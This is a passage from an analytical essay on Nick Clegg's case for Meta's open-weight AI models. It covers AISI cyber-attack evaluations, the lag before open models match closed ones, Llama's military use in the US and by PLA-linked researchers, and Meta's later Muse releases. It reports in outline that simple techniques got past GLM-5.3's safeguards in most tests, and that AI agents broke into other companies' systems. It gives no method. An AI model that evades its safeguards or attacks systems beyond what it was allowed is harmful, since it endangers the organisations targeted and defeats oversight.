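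AISI's results allow a rough check on how much warning this gives. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the first model to complete the test was Anthropic's closed model Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded in three of ten attempts. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. If a downloadable model follows four to seven months later, it will complete the test between 7 August and 7 November 2026.

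The calculation assumes that a lag measured across several tests applies to this one and stays constant, and that developers keep publishing weights. It also counts a single completed attempt as a match. AISI warned that its figures did not predict how quickly open models would follow Mythos Preview's large jump.

The estimate was slightly too late. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that Kimi K3, another Moonshot model, had completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that it later did so. If the company kept to its schedule, the interval was 111 days, or a little under four months.

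Kimi K3 was still weaker than Mythos Preview, reaching step 17 on average against step 22. In a separate test on 41 software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the strongest closed models managed on about 20. GLM-5.3 was a closer match. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared its ability to build complete attacks with that of Mythos Preview in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. The American institute had published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, so the model arrived within about five months, inside the predicted range.

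On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two closed OpenAI models had passed a much harder test. With their safeguards off, they broke into a simulated network that had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, and they succeeded in every completed run. Adding the same four to seven months to the report's date gives an estimate of April to July 2027 for a downloadable model to match them. It might happen sooner, because the two models were released before the report.

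### Whether Clegg's condition has been met

Clegg made "a different response" conditional on something like superintelligence becoming "more plausible". He did not say that governments or companies should wait until it existed.

By that standard, the condition has been met. Models that plan and carry out a long attack without human help are far from the "quite stupid" text predictors of 2023. Officials already treat the change as urgent. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

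Clegg was right that there was time, since nearly three years passed between his article and Mythos Preview. Guardrails for open-weight models did not keep pace. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in publicising this result, but AISI, which has no such interest, also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models.

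Another response would be to delay open release until defenders have had time to prepare. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview by giving trusted defenders access first, which required keeping the weights private. Those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

However, a dangerous ability can spread without causing a disaster. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3, he had seen little public evidence of major change. He had concluded that an open release of Mythos Preview in April would have been more or less fine. By 30 October, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, he still largely held this view but was "nervous about it". A few months of evidence can't settle what later models will do.

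Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that the same defences could stop millions of other attacks. Henry Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, thought this was overstated because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a criminal gang can.

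An experiment on the Firefox browser supports Papadatos's point about speed. Firefox is open source, and its programmers publish corrected code before most users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn such corrections into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Public scrutiny still helps programmers find and fix holes, as Clegg argued, but an attacker with a capable model can now use a published fix to build an attack before users have installed the update.

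## The defense announcement and what followed

On 4 November 2024, the day before the US presidential election, Clegg announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Meta was making Llama available to US government agencies, "including those that are working on defense and national security applications", and to companies supporting their work. He had previously defended open models mainly as a way to make AI safer and spread its power, but now he also presented them as a way for the United States to stay ahead of China.

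### Who got access, and for what

Clegg named fourteen partner companies. Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and IBM run cloud services, Databricks and Snowflake manage data, and Accenture, Deloitte and Booz Allen are consultancies. The other five, Anduril, Leidos, Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Scale AI, are defence contractors.

Oracle was using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. Lockheed Martin was using it to write code and analyse data. Scale AI was fine-tuning it for tasks "such as planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". It called the result Defense Llama, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Clegg also suggested uses in logistics, cyber defence and tracking terrorist financing. None of his examples was a weapon, although finding an adversary's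 vulnerabilities is a step towards attacking that adversary.

Deccan Herald described the announcement as an exception to Meta's acceptable use policy, which banned military work and espionage. A spokesperson told reporters that Meta had made the same exception for the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States in the "Five Eyes" partnership. NDTV noted that Israel was not on the list. The exception allowed Britain the defence and intelligence uses that Clegg had already recommended at Chatham House.

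The reason he gave at Chatham House was that no data would go back to Meta. But agencies did not need open weights to use AI for sensitive work. At about the same time, Anthropic arranged to offer its closed Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir, on Amazon's servers. Llama let users work independently of its developer. Scale AI could retrain the model itself, and an agency could run it in its own data centre, which IBM was offering to support.

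### The argument for an American standard

Clegg wrote that as open models improved, a global open standard would probably emerge, as had happened with Linux and Android. This would happen "whether the United States engages or not", and the standard would become embedded in infrastructure, manufacturing, finance and online commerce. China was investing heavily in its own open models. He concluded that the United States and other democracies should want American open models to beat Chinese ones.

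Meyer, who counted 13 uses of "open source" in the post, thought it was mainly an attempt to present Meta's version of open source as the correct one, shortly after two organisations had published definitions that excluded Llama. Meta stood to gain if governments accepted its model as the American standard, though Clegg's argument would apply equally to an open model from any other American company.

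The argument only partly fits Clegg's earlier case for spreading power. He described a "virtuous circle" in which the United States kept its technological edge while access to AI spread around the world. Both can happen at once. A hospital in Leeds that runs Llama, for example, controls its own patient data regardless of what the United States gains.

Control is harder to share, because a standard gives power to the country that sets it as other countries come to depend on it. Clegg had told his audience in London that open source gave users "complete sovereignty", but he now told Americans that it could serve "the strategic and geopolitical interests of the United States and its closest allies". He also used Android as a model for the coming standard, though at Chatham House he had called it one of the internet's two "chokepoints". An AI standard that worked like Android would give billions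 of people the technology but leave most of the control with one American company.

There was a second difficulty, which was that China could download Llama too.

### ChatBIT

Three days before Clegg's post, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had already adapted Llama for military use (Pomfret and Pang, 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*). The six researchers came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They fine-tuned a version of Llama with 13 billion parameters on 100,000 military dialogue records to create ChatBIT, a tool to process intelligence and answer questions for operational decisions. In a paper that June, they proposed exploring later uses in strategic planning, simulation training and command.

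Two researchers at an aviation company with PLA ties also described using Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic warfare in the air, and another paper described using Llama for police intelligence.

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Pomfret and Pang pointed out that Meta had few ways to enforce that policy on a public model. Meta also argued that one outdated American model was "irrelevant" when China was investing more than $1 trillion to overtake the United States and Chinese companies were releasing their own open models just as fast.

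ChatBIT may not have worked very well. Its makers wrote that it beat models about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they did not explain how they measured this or say whether anyone had put it into service, and Reuters could not confirm its abilities. Meta's Joelle Pineau called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models. Her objection was weak because developers need trillions of tokens to build a language model from scratch, which Meta had already done. Fine-tuning takes far less data, which is why people download weights.

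It is also unclear which Llama model the researchers used for ChatBIT. Reuters called it Llama 2 but dated its release to February 2023, when Meta announced the first LLaMA, and both came in a 13-billion-parameter version. If it was the first LLaMA, which Meta licensed only for research and which then leaked, ChatBIT is evidence about the effects of a leak. The electronic warfare paper is better evidence about Clegg's policy of open release because it used Llama 2, which anyone could download for free.

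Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, thought the discovery was important because it was the first substantial evidence that PLA experts were systematically trying to use open models, especially Meta's. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, doubted that the United States could have prevented it, because the best American and Chinese AI scientists work together too closely.

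The House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party publicly noted the story. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said it showed the need for export controls under the proposed ENFORCE Act. Such controls would have threatened Meta's whole approach, since nobody can publish a file to the world and keep it out of China. Meyer saw a further problem in Llama's license conditions, because open-source encryption software avoids American export restrictions only when people can pass it on freely. He doubted that Clegg's post was a reaction to the Reuters report, because Meta could hardly have assembled so many partners in a few days. But he thought Meta wanted to head off reactions like McCaul's.

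Meta's argument to Reuters about marginal risk was reasonable, because a military that can build or download good Chinese models gains little from an old American one. But the argument limits what Clegg could promise Washington. The PLA and the Pentagon could download the same Llama, so the weights gave neither side an advantage. Any American advantage had to come from what contractors added, such as private data, secure computers and skilled staff.

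Others continued to take ChatBIT seriously. In July 2025, RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, urged governments to pay closer attention to military uses of open models (RSIS, 2025).

### Objections, defences and use by US agencies

In *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software* (2024), Zena Assaad of the Australian National University also objected to the American exception, writing that the decision appeared to contravene Meta's own policy and created a moral dilemma for everyone who used Llama. The dilemma is sharpest for programmers who publish improvements to the model. Clegg had counted "the contributions of thousands of developers around the world" among the benefits of open source, and defence contractors could now use those contributions too. Linux programmers have long been in the same position, but Linux never had a policy forbidding military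 use.

DeepLearning.AI gave the decision qualified support. It argued that "peace-loving nations" face hard security problems that AI can help with, and that military uses of AI include search and rescue as well as targeting. It also asked developers to follow international guidelines on human rights and oversight that more than 60 countries had endorsed. Clegg had made a similar commitment in his post, citing an American-backed declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Neither document gave Meta a way to check what an agency did with its copy.

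Lockheed Martin (2024), a partner in the arrangement, defended it on practical grounds. Its engineers had built Llama into LMText Navigator, a tool that processes large amounts of company data on Lockheed's own machines. More than 40,000 employees were already using the tool, mostly for office work rather than military operations.

Access widened in September 2025, when the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the US government, announced an arrangement to support the use of Llama in every federal department and agency (GSA, 2025). Meta's *Accelerating AI Adoption Across the Federal Government* (2025) said that agencies' technical teams could build on the models for free while keeping full control of sensitive data. These announcements show that agencies could easily use Llama, but they do not show how many did or what they achieved. Within months Meta had moved its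 main effort to a closed model. Agencies could keep their copies of Llama, but they could no longer count on Meta to release a better version.

### Which open models people adopted

Clegg was right that Chinese developers would compete to supply the world's open models, and they soon overtook American developers. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the use of open models by region, dates the change to the releases of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. V3 and R1 came out within three months of Clegg's post. Chinese developers then took more than half of downloads, and their lead kept growing.

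| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Total tracked downloads, all regions | 339 million (March 2025) | 2.04 billion (March 2026) |
| China's share of new models built on open ones | 10% (November 2023) | 70% (February 2026) |
| The European Union's share of the same | 58% at its peak | 4% (February 2026) |
| China's share of text processed by open models on OpenRouter | 2.8% | over 70%, 14 months later |

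By February 2026, then, the United States and every other country outside China and the EU shared at most 26% of new derived models.

None of these measures is perfect. One company may download the same model thousands of times, and many derived models have no users. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models through one account, attracts people who like to switch between models. But the measures have different weaknesses and support the same conclusion.

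Among scientists, China's lead is smaller. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined research papers that each used a single model family. Chinese models made up 60.5% of the open-weight choices, and Alibaba's Qwen alone made up 49.9%. Qwen appeared in 22.0% of the papers, Google's Gemma in 1.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS in 0.7%.

Developers left American models for Chinese ones in little more than a year, which is a problem for Clegg's forecast of a lasting standard. He compared open models to Linux and Android because companies build on such systems and find them hard to leave. Most programs that use a language model send it text and receive text back, so changing the model can be fairly easy. A contractor that has spent months fine-tuning and testing a model for classified work will find it harder. So far, open models look more like competing products than a common foundation, and China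 may lose its lead as America did.

In November 2024 Clegg recommended open models as a way to build the world's technology on American standards, but he soon sounded less confident about American leadership. In September 2025 he asked Semafor, "Do you really think American technology is going to prevail without any hindrance?" and said he did not see that happening in AI. By 2026 he was content for countries to use the leading Chinese models, and The PIE News reported that he recommended open models as a way for Britain to depend less on American technology.

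He was speaking for an American company then, and by 2026 he had a different employer. His later position is closer to what he had said about sovereignty at Chatham House, and he had dropped the claim that it matters a great deal which country the leading open model comes from.

### Meta after Clegg

Meta's commitment to open release weakened within months of Clegg's departure. Llama 4 was poorly received when it came out in April 2025. In July, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", according to Fortune (2025). A year earlier he had called open source "necessary for a positive AI future".

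Late in 2025, Meta began to focus on Spark, a closed model meant to compete with the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Egypt Independent's *Meta just picked a side in a big debate* (2026). Seol (2026), a reporter for the Korean news site iNews24, attributed the shift to Llama's disappointing performance.

Meta changed direction again on 10 August 2026. It released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer, and promised to release those of Muse Spark 1.2, which Fortune (2026) described as Meta's most advanced model on the market. On the same day Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay, *The Future Is for Everyone*. In it he combined two arguments that Clegg had made in 2023 and 2024: that control of superintelligence by a few companies or governments would harm everyone else, and that the United States and its allies should lead in open models.

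Zuckerberg opposed restrictions on foreign open models, arguing that they would leave people with worse, more centralised AI. He wanted American law to make it easier to train on data and to distil other models, which means training on their output. "You can learn from anything you can observe," he wrote. Meta had forbidden distillation in the Llama 2 licence.

Many critics disliked the essay for different reasons. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quoted Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute. He noted that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far smarter. Aguirre wanted governments to pause advanced AI development. He objected to building such systems at all, so a closed release would not have satisfied him.

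Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg that open models matter, partly because people need them to defend voting and benefits systems against AI-assisted hacking. But he said that only Meta would gain if everyone used Meta's models. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), also accepted much of Zuckerberg's argument but distrusted him. Masnick blamed him more than anyone for turning an open web into closed social networks, and thought Zuckerberg had discovered the dangers of concentrated power only because Meta was losing the AI race.

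Meta published the promised weights as Muse Spark Open on 15 October, just over nine weeks after Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that they would come "in coming weeks". PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this was the model Zuckerberg had promised. It has 816 billion weights and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) also describes the model as suited to coding and long tasks with many steps.

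By October, however, Spark 1.2 was no longer Meta's best model. Meta had released version 1.3 in early September and would not say whether it would open the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Three days before Muse Spark Open came out, Meta announced a more capable series, available through an API (Meta, 2026, *Muse Wonder*). Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Under Clegg, by contrast, Meta had released Llama 3.1 openly while calling it frontier-level.

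Wang kept Clegg's argument about standards. He wanted the centre of open development to stay in the United States. He expected Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and considered foreign adoption of its core principles a good result.

Meta released the two new models under different licences. Glimmer has Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that does not restrict who may use the model or for what. Muse Spark Open has Meta's own licence with "limited commercial terms" and is free for "many developers". Meta also said that the larger model had received extra safety training and met the thresholds in its framework for severe risks, and Zuckerberg promised that an independent board would approve the criteria for releases. These measures begin to answer how Meta would recognise a language model too dangerous to release, which Clegg had left open. The thresholds matter more than the extra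 training because anyone with the weights can try to remove that training.

### The motives of 2023

Meta opened its models while it was behind, closed them when it tried to catch the leaders, and opened them again after Chinese companies had taken over the field. This sequence fits well with Masnick's explanation that Meta favours openness when it helps the company's market position. It also fits Seol's reading of the 2026 return as an attempt to win customers from OpenAI and Anthropic and compete with China. In Clegg's time, as he said himself, Meta could afford not to sell access to Llama, but it now sells access to its best models.

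Safety concerns could explain some of the same decisions. Clegg always accepted that a company should keep some models closed, and Muse Wonder may be more dangerous than Llama was. We could tell the two explanations apart if Meta opened its best model after finding it safe, or withheld a weaker one that it judged dangerous. Meta did the latter with its speech models while Clegg was there. Wang gave both security and performance as reasons for the decision on Wonder, so that decision doesn't show which explanation is right.

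The later record is also mostly about other people. Clegg left before Meta turned to closed models, and in September 2026 he reminded an interviewer that he no longer spoke for the company, as Constantin reported. Zuckerberg's changes of course show that open release was a policy Meta could drop, but they are much weaker evidence of whether Clegg believed what he said in July 2023. Meta's internal discussions from before the release of Llama 2 would be better evidence of why the company released the model, but even those might reveal little about Clegg.
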